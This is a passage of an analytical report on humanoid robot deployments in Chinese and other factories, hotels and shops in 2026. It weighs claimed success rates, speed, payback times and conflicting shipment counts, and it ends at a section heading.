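If all eight robots worked throughout the 64 hours, each completed a task about every 28 seconds. AGIBOT says one operation takes 18 to 20 seconds, so the robots may have spent about a third of their time waiting for tablets or test machines. Some waiting is normal on a production line, which can't run faster than its slowest step, but it means the livestream didn't test the robots at full speed.

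The line produced about 275 tablets an hour. In April, AGIBOT (2026) had claimed "up to 310" an hour and about 3,000 per shift. The June average of just over 2,900 a day is close to the claimed output per shift, even though AGIBOT used more robots than in April. The additional robots took over more stations but didn't make the line faster.

Accounts also differ on the working hours. The Shanghai Municipal Government's article says the trial ran "24/7", which would be 144 hours over six days, and The Robot Report gives a total of about 100. But 高 reports a daily schedule of 8 a.m. to 7 p.m., matching the factory's own hours. Six such days make 66 hours, which fits AGIBOT's total of just over 64.

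The robots had 13 hours off every night, when engineers could check and repair them. This matters for the robots' cost as well as their stability, because Yao's argument that a robot can pay for itself assumed a workstation that would otherwise need two shifts of workers. AGIBOT says the G2 can work both shifts, but the livestream covered only one.

Robots with a high success rate can still lose a lot of time to stoppages. In July AGIBOT (2026) said that downtime at Longcheer had stayed below 4%, which over 64 hours could mean up to about two and a half hours. If 4 to 9 failures each took two minutes to fix, like the stacked tablets, they would explain only 8 to 18 minutes of that. The real downtime may have been far below 4%, since AGIBOT had quoted the same "below 4%" in April. But a factory manager would want the actual number, because a stoppage keeps people further down the line waiting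 whether or not it counts as a failed task.

### People, robot arms and cost

The livestream doesn't show how much human work the result required. Gasgoo points out that the public materials don't fully explain how long the robots take to recover from a fault or how many engineers support them. 紫牛新闻 says the robots worked without "continuous" human intervention, which doesn't rule out occasional help. If eight robots need two engineers standing by, they save much less labour than eight robots that run alone.

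It is also unclear whether the robots keep up with human workers. Yi reports that 310 tablets an hour matches two human workstations. If two robots achieved that in April, each was about as fast as a person. But the headline of 第一财经's *速度不及人工、成本高于机械臂，3C代工厂为何重押人形机器人？* (2026), published the day after the livestream ended, describes the robots as slower than human workers and more expensive than robot arms. AGIBOT's totals can't resolve this because they don't include the output of a human team doing the same job or the price of the robots.

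The comparison with robot arms is more important. Our Today claims that ordinary programmed equipment could not have done the April job, but Zhang Long told National Business Daily that Longcheer already uses robot arms widely to test phones and tablets. He described the G2 as a mobile base, a robot arm and a brain combined. The newspaper's reporter wondered whether it would be cheaper to put an arm on a mobile base, or to give existing arms more computing power. Ai Wen, an AGIBOT project director, replied that a humanlike shape makes it easier to train robots on recordings of people. That could matter a great deal for a general-purpose robot, but it is a weak reason to buy one that only loads test machines.

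### Flexibility and training for each job

AGIBOT's main answer to the comparison with robot arms is that its robots are more flexible. In its closing statement, the company accepts that traditional automation is still highly effective for fixed, fast and standardized work. It argues that its own robots are better when tasks change more often and the surroundings are less predictable.

Li Long told 证券时报 that traditional equipment takes a long time to change over and works poorly when one line makes several kinds of tablet. Zhang Long added that Longcheer can move the robots to other jobs when orders rise or fall, but its arms have to stay in place. AGIBOT says the G2 needs no custom tooling and at most four hours of retraining for a new product. If these claims hold up in regular use, a factory that often changes products could save a lot of time, even if each robot costs more than an arm.

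But the closing statement reports tens of thousands of repetitions of nearly the same movement, and no changeovers during the six days. AGIBOT concedes that ordinary automation already does this kind of repetitive work well. The livestream is therefore strong evidence of reliability, but only indirect evidence of the flexibility that is supposed to justify using a humanoid.

Li Long told Shanghai Observer that robot brains have not yet reached their "Scaling Law" moment and can't work out how to do a job just by looking at it. For each new use, Longcheer has to work with the algorithm team on pre-training and post-training for that process. This is consistent with the four-hour figure, because switching to another tablet at the same test machine is much easier than learning a different job. Li helped to run the project and had good reason to praise it, so his remark about its limits deserves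 particular weight.

In the same week that AGIBOT's robots reached 99.99% at Longcheer, AGIBOT manager Ai Wen put today's robot brains at the level of GPT-1, several model generations short of GPT-3.5, and blamed a lack of data about everyday human life. OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018, so this agrees with Yao's view in April that robotics is where language models were in 2017 and 2018.

On 27 November AGIBOT announced that the G2 had also begun fitting speaker units on Longcheer's production line, according to IT之家's *智元：精灵 G2 机器人在龙旗科技产线正式承担喇叭 BOX 安装任务并实现并线生产* (2026). This was somewhat late, since Shanghai Observer had reported in June that AGIBOT's robots would start precision assembly in the third quarter. AGIBOT says the same robot can load tablets and fit speakers without custom modifications, which is better evidence of flexibility than another week of loading tablets would be. The announcement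 doesn't include a success rate or how long the robots took to learn the new job. The training time would be especially useful because it would show how much they could reuse from the thousands of hours they had already worked.

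## Robots at work in factories, hotels and shops

AGIBOT's robots took on a second job at Longcheer, fitting speakers, but most humanoids in factories still have only one. Since 2025 several carmakers, battery makers and electronics companies have put them on production lines, usually to move things from one place to another. Hotels and shops have started trying them too. The published results from these deployments are patchier than Longcheer's, but some cover much longer periods, and a few of the most useful figures come from customers.

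### Loading battery cells at SAIC-GM

SAIC-GM, a Chinese joint venture between SAIC and General Motors, uses an AGIBOT robot to pick up and load individual battery cells on the line that makes batteries for its Buick Electra E7. The robot started work on 27 March 2026, Wang (2026) reported in China Daily. AGIBOT built it on the A2-W, the wheeled model that Fulin bought for its car-parts factory, according to the Pudong government's *Pudong advances embodied AI as AgiBot teams up with CUHK and SAIC-GM* (2026).

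The carmaker had reason to try a humanoid robot. Loading cells by hand exposes workers to high voltage, and conventional industrial robots are bulky and inflexible, according to Gasgoo's *SAIC's First Humanoid Robot Employee Officially "Starts Work"*.

SAIC-GM has given very different impressions of the robot's speed. Battery-Tech Network's *SAIC-GM Introduces Wheeled Humanoid Robot in Electra E7 Line* reports a cycle time of about two seconds per piece, fast enough to keep up with the line. But the company's head of intelligent equipment technology for powertrains said in July, in Gasgoo's *SAIC-GM's Xu Xiaoshun* (2026), that the robot loads just over 1,000 cells a day on a single shift, or 80% of what a person can do.

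At two seconds each, the robot would load 1,000 cells in 33 minutes, but over an eight-hour shift that total works out to one cell every 29 seconds. The two-second figure may cover only part of the job, or the robot may move several cells at once. Shanghai Observer reports that it can process images of several cells within a second, which would fit the second explanation. The daily total is the better measure of the robot's output, and it implies that a person would load about 1,250 cells a day.

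SAIC's investment arm has backed AGIBOT, so Xu had little to gain by telling an industry conference that the robot was slower than a person. That makes his remark more credible. SAIC has also published a price, which CCTV+'s *China-Embodied Humanoid Robot/Auto Sector* (2026) puts at about 400,000 yuan, or $58,000. Speed and cost are therefore clearer here than at most sites. Success rate and stability are less clear, although Xu said that stability and the time between failures remain the biggest problems for robots on legs.

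AGIBOT has since found more customers for similar work. In November its G2 robots began loading and unloading trays on a chip-testing floor at the semiconductor company JCET in Shanghai, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Lands a Major Customer in Semiconductor Packaging* (2026). The same month, Gasgoo reported that AGIBOT and Lens Technology, which makes glass and other phone parts, planned to put dozens of G2s on phone-testing lines. Both jobs closely resemble the one at Longcheer, so AGIBOT can reuse much of what it learned there.

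### UBTech's Walkers in car and electronics plants

UBTech, a publicly traded robot maker in Shenzhen, has more industrial customers. It says its Walker S1 carries goods alongside driverless vehicles at a BYD car factory. At a SANY wind-power factory, the newer Walker S2 takes sleeves off bolts, sorts the bolts onto conveyors, moves full trays to storage racks and fetches empty ones with human workers. Walker S2 also supplied parts for assembling a logistics vehicle at a Foxconn research centre. The vehicle belongs to UQI, a UBTech subsidiary, so UBTech was partly its own customer in that case.

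These jobs are alike for commercial reasons. Ang quotes Jianxin Pang, a UBTech vice-president, as saying that the company is "starting with relatively common scenarios with a big enough market" to help it earn back its investment. Once engineers have taught a robot to move boxes, UBTech can sell that skill to hundreds of factories, whereas it would have to recover the cost of a skill that only one factory needs from that factory alone. But because moving boxes is so common, the robots have to compete with conveyors, forklifts and robot arms that factories can already buy.

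In January 2026 Michael Tam, UBTech's chief brand officer, told the Financial Times that the company's Walker S2 robot was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality (*Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer*, The Irish Times, 2026). At 50%, a robot would need 16 hours to do the work of one eight-hour shift. At 30%, it would need almost 27 hours, so it couldn't replace one worker even by running day and night.

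Tam said UBTech hoped to reach 80% by 2027. Kelvin Lau, an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, thought that might be enough for factories because robots don't need breaks or holidays. Longer running time would also help. Walker S2 can change its own battery, and TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026) reports that UBTech launched a successor on 29 November with longer operating time and more onboard computing power.

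In January, though, a person still had to change the robot's hands when it switched to a different kind of task. A factory that wants it to stack boxes in the morning and handle small parts in the afternoon therefore needs someone to refit it, which weakens the main reason for buying a general-purpose robot. Tam hoped to solve this in 2026 with a multifunctional hand.

Even so, UBTech sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026 for 590 million yuan, according to Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026). That averages about 640,000 yuan per robot, but the revenue includes custom solutions, so the average isn't directly comparable with SAIC's 400,000 yuan.

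UBTech has yet to collect much of its revenue. Huxiu's *同样卖超10亿元，优必选和宇树的财务曲线为何反着来？* (2026) reports that customers owed the company 1.68 billion yuan at the end of June, more than its total revenue of 1.27 billion for the half-year. The debt covers all of UBTech's businesses, not just humanoids, and slow payment doesn't prove that customers are unhappy. But a factory that has received a robot may not yet have paid for it or found regular work for it.

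### Two suppliers at CATL

CATL, the Chinese battery maker, uses humanoids from two startups. The first is Galbot, whose wheeled S1 carries materials and picks components for battery modules and packs. According to a CATL post cited by Monika (2026) in *CATL, Galbot partner to scale embodied AI robots for industrial deployment*, the robot's two arms can carry a combined 50 kilograms, and it can run continuously for up to eight hours on its battery. Its cameras position it to within about a centimetre, which is precise enough for carrying parts but much coarser than the 0.1 millimetres SAIC-GM reports for its cell-loading robot.

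Yang (2026) reports in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%* that Galbot launched the S1 in January 2026 and announced in March that the robot had passed acceptance on a CATL production line. Acceptance is meaningful because the customer normally checks that a machine meets the agreed specification. However, CATL has an interest in the robot's success, since it supplies the S1's battery cells and plans to offer maintenance and repairs for robots like it.

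The second supplier, Spirit AI, has "tens" of its wheeled Moz1 robots on production lines at CATL and the retailer JD.com, according to AsiaOne. JD.com has also invested in Spirit AI. Spirit AI expects robots to enter homes much later than factories.

Neither deployment has a published speed that we can compare with a person's. The S1's specifications list a 50-kilogram load and eight hours of battery life, but the robot could still be far slower than the worker it replaced. CATL's use of two suppliers suggests real interest, and perhaps that it hasn't decided which robot is better.

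### Figure at BMW

The best-documented case outside China is at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two Figure 02 robots, from the American company Figure AI, finished an 11-month pilot there. They took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture for welding. The robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours of running time and contributed to more than 30,000 BMW X3s, or about three parts per car.

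That works out at 72 parts an hour. Each robot took about 50 seconds per part if the 1,250 hours are the two robots' combined total, or about 100 seconds if each robot ran for that long. The magazine describes 10-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, or roughly 2,400 hours over 11 months, so the robots ran for about half the scheduled time at most. They may have started with shorter shifts or spent a lot of time stopped.

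BMW's pilot, in which a robot only had to put a part in the right place, had goals for cycle time, placement accuracy and how often people had to step in. These are close to Yao's measures, apart from cost.

BMW is continuing with Figure, but on a different job. In Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*, Ulrich Wieland, a vice-president at the plant, said BMW was looking forward to using the newer Figure 03 for sequencing, or putting parts in the order the production line needs them. BMW probably learned something useful, since it is continuing after 11 months. But if loading sheet metal had been a clear commercial success, we might also expect BMW to add more robots at the welding station.

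### Pilots, purchases and routine work

Companies use "deployed" for everything from a trial to a permanent job. The stages look like this:

| Deployment | Robots | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| UBTech at Airbus | Not stated by Airbus | Early concept testing, January 2026 |
| Figure at BMW | 2 | Pilot completed in 2025 |
| AGIBOT at Lens Technology | Dozens | Planned, November 2026 |
| AGIBOT at Fulin | Nearly 100 | Purchase announced in August 2025 |
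| AGIBOT at JCET | A first batch | On the production line, November 2026 |
| Spirit AI at CATL and JD.com | Tens | On production lines, September 2026 |
| Galbot at CATL | Not stated by CATL | In production use, June 2026 |
| AGIBOT at SAIC-GM | 1 | In mass production since March 2026 |

In January, Airbus described its work with UBTech as "a very early concept testing phase" and said it was also talking to other companies. By August, UBTech's results announcement, *优必选中期营收12.7亿，全尺寸人形机器人收入暴增1445%* (2026), listed Airbus first among its industrial customers. Both statements can be true, but a reader who saw only the second might think that humanoids were building aircraft.

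*UBTech*, a commentary from MERICS, a German research institute that specializes in China, concludes that the company's partnerships with technology giants have so far been limited to pilots and concept testing. Marco Wang of the research firm Interact Analysis told the Financial Times that most humanoid deployments in China were in government-sponsored research centres, which "doesn't really mean anything about commercial operations."

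A purchase is stronger evidence than a pilot because the customer has committed money. Jiefang Daily reports that Fulin's order was worth tens of millions of yuan. For nearly 100 robots, that is at least a couple of hundred thousand yuan each. But customers sometimes buy for reasons other than productivity. Tam said manufacturers were ordering Walkers partly because they feared falling behind competitors such as Tesla. SAIC and JD.com have invested in their suppliers, so they also gain if those suppliers do well.

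An announcement that a robot works at a named factory is fairly good evidence that it can do the job there, since the customer could contradict it. Such announcements are less reliable about how often the robot fails or needs help, because the maker chooses what to measure. They also give a biased picture of the industry, because makers have good reason to publicize a robot's first day at work and little reason to announce that a customer has put one in storage. An order from the same customer for more robots to do the same job would be more convincing than a new partnership.

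### How long a robot takes to pay for itself

SAIC's price and Xu's speed figure are enough for a rough payback calculation of our own. The time T that a robot takes to earn back its price is

T = P / (k·s·W − M)

P is the robot's price, k is the number of shifts it works, s is its speed as a fraction of a person's, W is the yearly cost of one worker, and M is the yearly cost of upkeep and electricity. We take P as 400,000 yuan and s as 0.8. The other values are assumptions. We assume that W is 100,000 yuan, including insurance, and that M is 10% of the robot's price, or 40,000 yuan. We also assume that output at 80% of human speed is worth 80% of a worker's pay, and we ignore interest and installation.

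On one shift, as at SAIC-GM, the robot saves 80,000 yuan in wages and costs 40,000 to run, so it takes ten years to pay for itself. Changing one or two assumptions makes a large difference:

| Case | Payback time |
|---|---|
| One shift at 80% of human speed | 10 years |
| Two shifts at 80% | 3.3 years |
| Two shifts at 100% | 2.5 years |
| Two shifts at 50% | 6.7 years |
| Two shifts at 80%, with a technician for every ten robots | 4.4 years |
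| One shift at 80%, where a worker costs 300,000 yuan | 2 years |

The technician in the fifth row costs 150,000 yuan a year, and the factory needs one on each shift.

Yao expects a robot to last two or three years at a workstation. To pay for itself in three years on two shifts, this robot would have to reach about 87% of human speed, or its price would have to fall to roughly 370,000 yuan. It is therefore close to breaking even if the factory has two shifts of work for it and hardly anyone has to look after it. Robots like UBTech's are further from breaking even. At 50% of human speed and a price of 640,000 yuan, UBTech's average revenue per robot, with upkeep still at 10%, a robot working two shifts a day would take almost 18 years to recover its cost, though part of that price is for custom work.

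The assumption about speed is generous, because if a robot working at 80% speed slows down the 20 people around it, the factory loses far more than a fifth of one worker's pay. Li Long of Longcheer told Shanghai Observer that robots have to match the pace of human workers.

Robots can have benefits besides saving wages. A company may be willing to pay extra to keep people away from high-voltage cells, and SAIC-GM reports that its robot improved ergonomics. If the robot works one shift a day and takes ten years to pay for itself, those benefits probably matter more to SAIC-GM than the saved wages. The last row also suggests that the robot could make economic sense sooner in countries with higher wages, if it costs the same and works equally well there.

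### A hotel with one humanoid

Service work in hotels and shops seems closer to the GPT-3.5 milestone than factory work, because robots there meet more strangers and more varied situations. Wan Bin, chief operating officer of the Shanghai company Keenon Robotics, told Ang that a hotel in the city has five robots, which welcome guests, bring room service, clean rooms and look after the restaurant. He expects this to become more common.

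Ang doesn't name the hotel, but the description closely matches the Shangri-La Traders at Shanghai's Hongqiao Airport, where Keenon introduced its robots in October 2025. Only one of the models there is humanoid. Boutique Hotel News' *Shangri-La adds humanoid to workforce at Shanghai hotel* and Horwath HTL's *Shangri-La Traders Shanghai + Keenon* describe what each one does:

| Model | Type | Job |
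|---|---|---|
| XMAN-R1 | Humanoid | Welcomes guests, answers questions and hands out gifts |
| W3 | Delivery robot | Takes items to rooms |
| S100 | Transport robot | Carries luggage |
| C40 | Cleaning robot | Cleans |
| T10 and T3 | Delivery robots | Carry food in the restaurant |

Even the humanoid has wheels, according to a reseller's page, Asia Satellite's *Keenon XMAN-R1 Wheeled Humanoid Robot*. Accounts differ on the number of robots. KEENON Robotics (2025) named six models when it announced the project, and in July 2026 it counted eight machines of six types in *Global Commercial Service Robot Shipments Leader KEENON Puts Humanoids to Work*. Wan may have been rounding, or the hotel may have changed its fleet.

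Yanko Design's *KEENON Humanoid Pours Drinks at GCS 2026, 100,000 Others Run Hotels* describes cleaning robots that run scheduled rounds of lobbies and corridors. This is simpler than a humanoid making beds and scrubbing a bath, which the mention of cleaning rooms could suggest. The article places this fleet of eight machines of six types at the Shangri-La in Hong Kong, but those numbers suggest that it has confused Hong Kong with Hongqiao.

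Keenon says it uses humanoids for interaction and specialized machines for frequent deliveries and cleaning. It has more than 100,000 service robots in use worldwide, and thinks true general-purpose humanoids are at least five years away. The hotel is therefore good evidence that robots can divide a building's routine work among themselves, but nearly all of that work is done by specialized machines, which don't depend on a GPT-3.5 moment.

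It is also unclear how well the arrangement works. Horwath HTL, a hotel consultancy, labels the case "Outcome-unverified" because it found no published performance figures. To judge the humanoid, a hotel manager would want to know how many questions it answers correctly and how many guests go to the human receptionist anyway.

### Twenty-four hours in a convenience store

AGIBOT tried a harder service job on 2 November 2026, when it put six G2 robots in a working convenience store in Shanghai and livestreamed them for 24 hours. They took orders, made coffee, served hot food, restocked shelves and cleaned. The company also invited inspectors to drop by and make the robots' work difficult. In Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026), Ren Guanghui, a vice-president of AGIBOT's research centre, said the company chose a shop because factory jobs are relatively fixed, while tasks in a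 shop interfere with one another. A robot filling a shelf may block the place where customers collect their orders, and that delay then causes several more.

AGIBOT reported 1,730 completed tasks and 683 customers. Five of the robots had these totals:

| Job | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Collecting and handing over orders | 369 |
| Patrolling and restocking | 277 |
| Making coffee | 147 |
| Clearing tables | 128 |
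| Serving hot food | 126 |

These add up to 1,047. The remaining 683 tasks match the number of customers, so AGIBOT probably counted each customer the sixth robot greeted as a task. If so, greetings made up about two-fifths of the total.

The robots averaged about 12 tasks an hour each, compared with almost 130 at Longcheer. But they had to wait for customers, fewer than 30 of whom came in each hour, and the store needed only about six coffees an hour. The test therefore shows little about the robots' top speed. The totals also don't show how often someone had to help, although Ren said AGIBOT tracked both the success rate and human takeovers.

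AGIBOT "passed" four robots and failed two, and the failures are more informative. The restocking robot seldom started work on its own and couldn't keep up with the store. The table-clearing robot strayed from its route and left the shop. Even the hot-food robot, which passed, occasionally dropped a corn cob. Leaving the building would be unacceptable in a factory robot, but problems like these are to be expected when the surroundings keep changing, and AGIBOT deserves credit for reporting them.

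All six robots were the same model doing different jobs, which is some evidence that the hardware is flexible. But each robot kept to its own role, whereas a human assistant on the night shift would make the coffee, restock the shelves and clear the tables, and switch between these tasks without being told. That comes closer to what Yao's forecast requires, and one day in one shop didn't test whether a single robot could do it.

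### Pharmacies and guided tours

Galbot has taken a narrower approach to retail. It works with Meituan, the Chinese delivery company, on automated pharmacies, and is rapidly opening its own "Galaxy Space Capsule" outlets across the country, Yang reports. Medicine is a sensible first product because most of it comes in small, rigid boxes and the pharmacy decides where each box goes. The robot rarely has to handle an irregular object in an unexpected place, such as a dropped corn cob.

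These outlets also produce training data. Counterpoint Research, the market research firm whose findings Yang summarizes, describes offline retail, including unstaffed pharmacies, as an important setting for collecting it. How much the recordings help robots reach Yao's milestone depends on how varied they are. A thousand pharmacies with the same shelves would add many hours of recordings but relatively few new situations.

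Guide robots are more common than robot shop assistants. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, AGIBOT had more than 30 robots giving directions, answering questions and putting on demonstrations. It also has projects with Sichuan Cultural Tourism and Guangzhou Railway, where robots lead tours and help travellers find their way. Guides have to move safely through crowds and hold a conversation, and language models already converse well. Guides rarely have to pick anything up, so their success is weak evidence that robots will soon manage ordinary physical chores.

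### Whether a working robot needs a human shape

At most of these sites, a simpler machine does or could do much of the work. Keenon's T10 carries up to 40 kilograms of food through gaps 59 centimetres wide, while AGIBOT's A3 Ultra, a full-size humanoid for public places, lifts five kilograms per arm. At BMW, the humanoid placed sheet metal on a fixture, and a conventional six-axis robot did the welding. Analysts quoted in the Financial Times interview argued that humanoids are harder to run than fixed arms or conveyors because they need their own power supply and have many more complex joints.

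Legs are the hardest part of the humanoid shape to justify. Xu told the conference that a humanoid of more than 100 pounds suddenly toppling over is enough to make a safety engineer "break into a cold sweat." He prefers wheels for now because they are more efficient in a factory and less alarming for the people nearby. China's new national standards class both legged and wheeled kinds as humanoid. Most of the factory robots described here, including AGIBOT's, Galbot's and Spirit AI's, run on wheels, so in practice the argument over the humanoid shape is mostly about arms and a torso.

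Makers and their customers reply that the upper body fits into places designed for people. SAIC-GM's robot takes up less than 15% of the floor space of a conventional automated station. AGIBOT says a factory doesn't have to rebuild its line to use one. It also says it integrated its robots into Longcheer's line in 36 hours, although Yao has said the first workstation took about four months to set up. Lau thinks humanoids could be useful in factories that weren't originally designed for automation. A delivery robot like the T10 needs someone to put the plates on it, and a robot with arms could eventually do that too.

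These are good arguments for a compact machine with two arms, but they don't show that it's cheaper than an arm on a mobile base, which National Business Daily's reporter asked about and which would fit into many of the same spaces. The stronger argument is that one design can serve many customers. AGIBOT sells the same G2 to load tablets, handle chip trays and work in a shop, so it can spread the cost of development and buy parts in bulk. Even if each robot only ever does one job, a standard body produced in the thousands could cost less than a specialized machine produced in dozens.

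That advantage shrinks if every new job needs different hands and weeks of training, as much factory work still does. Xu imagines factories eventually having equal numbers of industrial robots, collaborative robots (arms that can work safely beside people), humanoids and human workers, so he doesn't expect humanoids to replace other machines. The humanoids there would do the jobs that change too often to justify a special machine, and they would need much more of the breadth Yao predicts.

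## Who is buying humanoid robots

The factories, hotels and shops with published robot numbers have only a few hundred humanoids in total. Makers shipped at least 19,000 in the first half of 2026 alone, so most must have gone to other buyers. Their reasons for buying matter to Yao's forecast, because a robot that only has to dance at a shopping centre doesn't need the broad, reliable skills of the GPT-3.5 milestone.

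### Five counts of the same six months

Market research firms differ on how many humanoids companies shipped. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 worldwide. IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026).

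Two Chinese industry groups have much higher figures. ChinaTechNews (2026) reports that the Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance counted over 30,000 humanoid robots from Chinese makers alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports an even higher count from the Committee of 100.

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped | Growth in a year | AGIBOT's shipments |
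|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 | 272% | 8,400 |
| Counterpoint | Over 22,000 | Nearly 300% | 9,700 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | 432% | Over 8,600 |
| Scene Application Alliance | Over 30,000 (Chinese makers) | – | – |
| Committee of 100 | Over 40,000 (from China) | – | – |

Smart Analytics Global's figures for AGIBOT, Unitree and the whole market are all 13% to 16% below Counterpoint's. Forbes pointed out that the two research firms also rank the same five makers in the same order. They are evidently measuring much the same market, and Smart Analytics Global may just define a shipment more strictly.

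IDC counted about 1,100 fewer AGIBOT robots than Counterpoint did, but about 4,000 more from other makers. The growth rate IDC reported implies that it counted only about 4,700 humanoids in the first half of 2025, fewer than either competitor did. A broader definition alone wouldn't explain the extra robots, since it should have raised the 2025 count too. IDC may have found more of the small makers that began selling in 2026.

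Firms can define "humanoid" and "shipment" differently. IDC includes wheeled models, and IT Brief Australia reports that these sell mainly for data collection, manufacturing and warehouse work. A firm that left them out would miss AGIBOT's G2 and most other factory humanoids. The investment bank Morgan Stanley counts only sales to outside customers, leaving out prototypes, trial units and robots that the maker uses itself, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again*.

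Even one company's figures can differ. Unitree announced in January that it had shipped over 5,500 humanoids in 2025 (CGTN, 2026), but its prospectus later put sales at 5,215 (Modern Robotics & A.I., *China's humanoid robot makers explained*, 2026). Unitree may have lent out the other robots or not yet booked them as sales. IDC had ranked AGIBOT first that year with about 5,200, so which company led the market could depend on the figure used.

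Shipments from small makers could explain the alliance's total. China has more than 140 humanoid makers, and if each of the smaller ones shipped about 60 robots that Counterpoint missed, the alliance's 30,000 would be right. A total of 40,000 would require Counterpoint to have missed more than 130 from each, which is harder to believe. Without the two groups' definitions, the research firms' estimates are safer to use.

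Figures for China's share can also count either robots sold by Chinese companies or robots bought in China. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Chinese makers had 95% of shipments by IDC's count. Gasgoo gives China's share as 77.9%, which appears to count robots by the buyer's country. If nearly every humanoid sold in China was Chinese-made, these shares imply that Chinese companies sent about 4,300 abroad. Smart Analytics Global's equivalent shares, 97% and 85%, imply about 2,300. This distinction doesn't explain the gaps between the worldwide totals, because those include every maker and every buyer.

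Sales kept growing after June. Counterpoint counted over 16,000 shipments in the third quarter and over 38,000 for the year so far, according to Eastmoney's *今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). AGIBOT shipped about 4,600 robots in the quarter, slightly below its quarterly average in the first half, and its share fell from 43% to 28.8%. UBTech shipped about 3,200, more than three times as many as in the previous six months, and its share rose from 4.4% to 19.8%.

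### The conflict over what the robots do

Counterpoint divides the first-half shipments by use:

| Use | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, research and data collection | Over 60% | Over 13,000 |
| Service and guiding, including retail | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

The first row combines two of Counterpoint's categories. Yang's Chinese summary shows that one includes commercial performances and the other includes education.

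Smart Analytics Global estimates that industrial and commercial uses make up more than 70% of shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier. In Counterpoint's figures, guiding, manufacturing and logistics add up to only 37%. The two firms can both be right only if Smart Analytics Global counts at least half of the robots in Counterpoint's first row as commercial. That is possible, because companies that rent out dancing robots or sell training data are commercial customers.

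Smart Analytics Global probably counts many robots that perform in shows as commercial. Unitree made 31% of the robots in its count, and Unitree's customers mostly want them for research, education and entertainment. If none of those uses were commercial, Unitree alone would account for roughly all of the 30% not classed as industrial or commercial. Nearly every AGIBOT robot would then have to be industrial or commercial, yet Counterpoint reports that AGIBOT's half-sized X2 is popular with firms that rent out robots for shows.

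The two percentages are then compatible, but we can learn little about productive work from the 70%. TechRepublic nevertheless introduced it by saying that humanoids are "no longer just dancing for the cameras." If Smart Analytics Global did mean mainly factories and warehouses, either it or Counterpoint must be badly wrong, and IDC's figures support Counterpoint. IDC (2026) found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours made up more than 85% of deployments in 2025, close to Counterpoint's figure of about 80% for roughly the same uses in early 2026.

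Reports about the two largest makers also fit Counterpoint's account. An AGIBOT executive told a conference in Lisbon that the company had sold more than 20,000 robots and had more than 1,000 working in Chinese factories, which is about one in twenty. Caixin reports that Unitree's robots are used mainly for shows and research and haven't yet reached production lines on a large scale.

Industry looks more important when measured by revenue, because factory robots tend to cost more than small entertainment robots. According to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* (2026), manufacturing and logistics together made up 23% of revenue in 2025, compared with 26% for entertainment and 22% for data production.

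### Laboratories, state companies and rental firms

Laboratories are a natural early market because a research team can learn from a robot that fails most of the time. Unitree's G1 costs $13,500 before tax and shipping, which many university departments can afford. Jiang Han, an analyst at the consultancy Pangoal, told the World Internet Conference (2026) that many shipments still go to universities and research institutes, and that the industry has yet to see large-scale purchasing "based on productivity demand."

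State-owned companies placed many of China's orders in 2025, which came to more than 2 billion yuan. *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley finding that these companies wanted robots for power plants, data centres and entertainment. Robots may be useful in some of these roles. But the government has made humanoids a national priority, so a state company can have good reasons to buy one that doesn't save it money.

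Many performing robots belong to rental firms. An event organizer can hire a robot for a day without paying the full price or learning to maintain it. AGIBOT has invested in one such platform, BOTSHARE, which offers robots from several makers. Rental makes shipment counts harder to interpret, because a robot that performs 200 times a year and one that spends the year in a warehouse each count as one shipment. Paid days per robot would measure demand much better.

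Theme parks and shops are now buying robots in larger numbers, and Counterpoint attributes most of the third-quarter growth to them and other public places. More than 300 AGIBOT robots were performing and leading tours at a Chimelong park in Zhuhai by autumn, and Counterpoint expects about 1,000 there by the end of the year. That would equal more than a fifth of AGIBOT's third-quarter shipments.

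Liu Yang, a co-founder of the humanoid maker Infiforce, said that many "so-called commercial orders" in 2025 were for public relations or data collection.

### Selling robots to data-collection centres

Data-collection centres can produce a lot of sales before any robot does useful work. Suppose a new centre buys 200 robots for 40 million yuan. The maker reports 200 shipments and 40 million yuan in revenue, but operators only steer the robots through chores to record the movements, and the robots do no work for customers. The centre may not need more robots the following year.

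Local governments often pay for much of this. They could provide 80% to 90% of the initial investment in such centres and in joint ventures, a source close to investors told Reuters (*China slows humanoid robot IPO rush as hype outruns reality*, The Straits Times, 2026). The source estimated that some companies' valuations could fall by 60% to 70% without the revenue from data centres. In September, Shao Tianlan, who heads the robotics company Mech-Mind, similarly alleged that some highly valued firms were relying on data centres and deals with related companies as they rushed to go public.

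Even if a robot in a data centre earns no money, its recordings could still help to bring about the milestone and enable later robots to do paid work. If 4,000 robots each produced four usable hours a day for 250 days, they would add 4 million hours in a year. That is eight times what Generalist reported in April, but only 4% of the 100 million hours Yao wants.

The recordings help more when they are varied, and centres with the same mock kitchens won't add much variety. Robots also compete with handheld grippers, which are cheaper. If more developers switch to grippers, data-collection centres will need fewer robots, and robot makers could lose some of their best customers before factories are ready to take their place as buyers.

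### Unitree's shares and AGIBOT's plans

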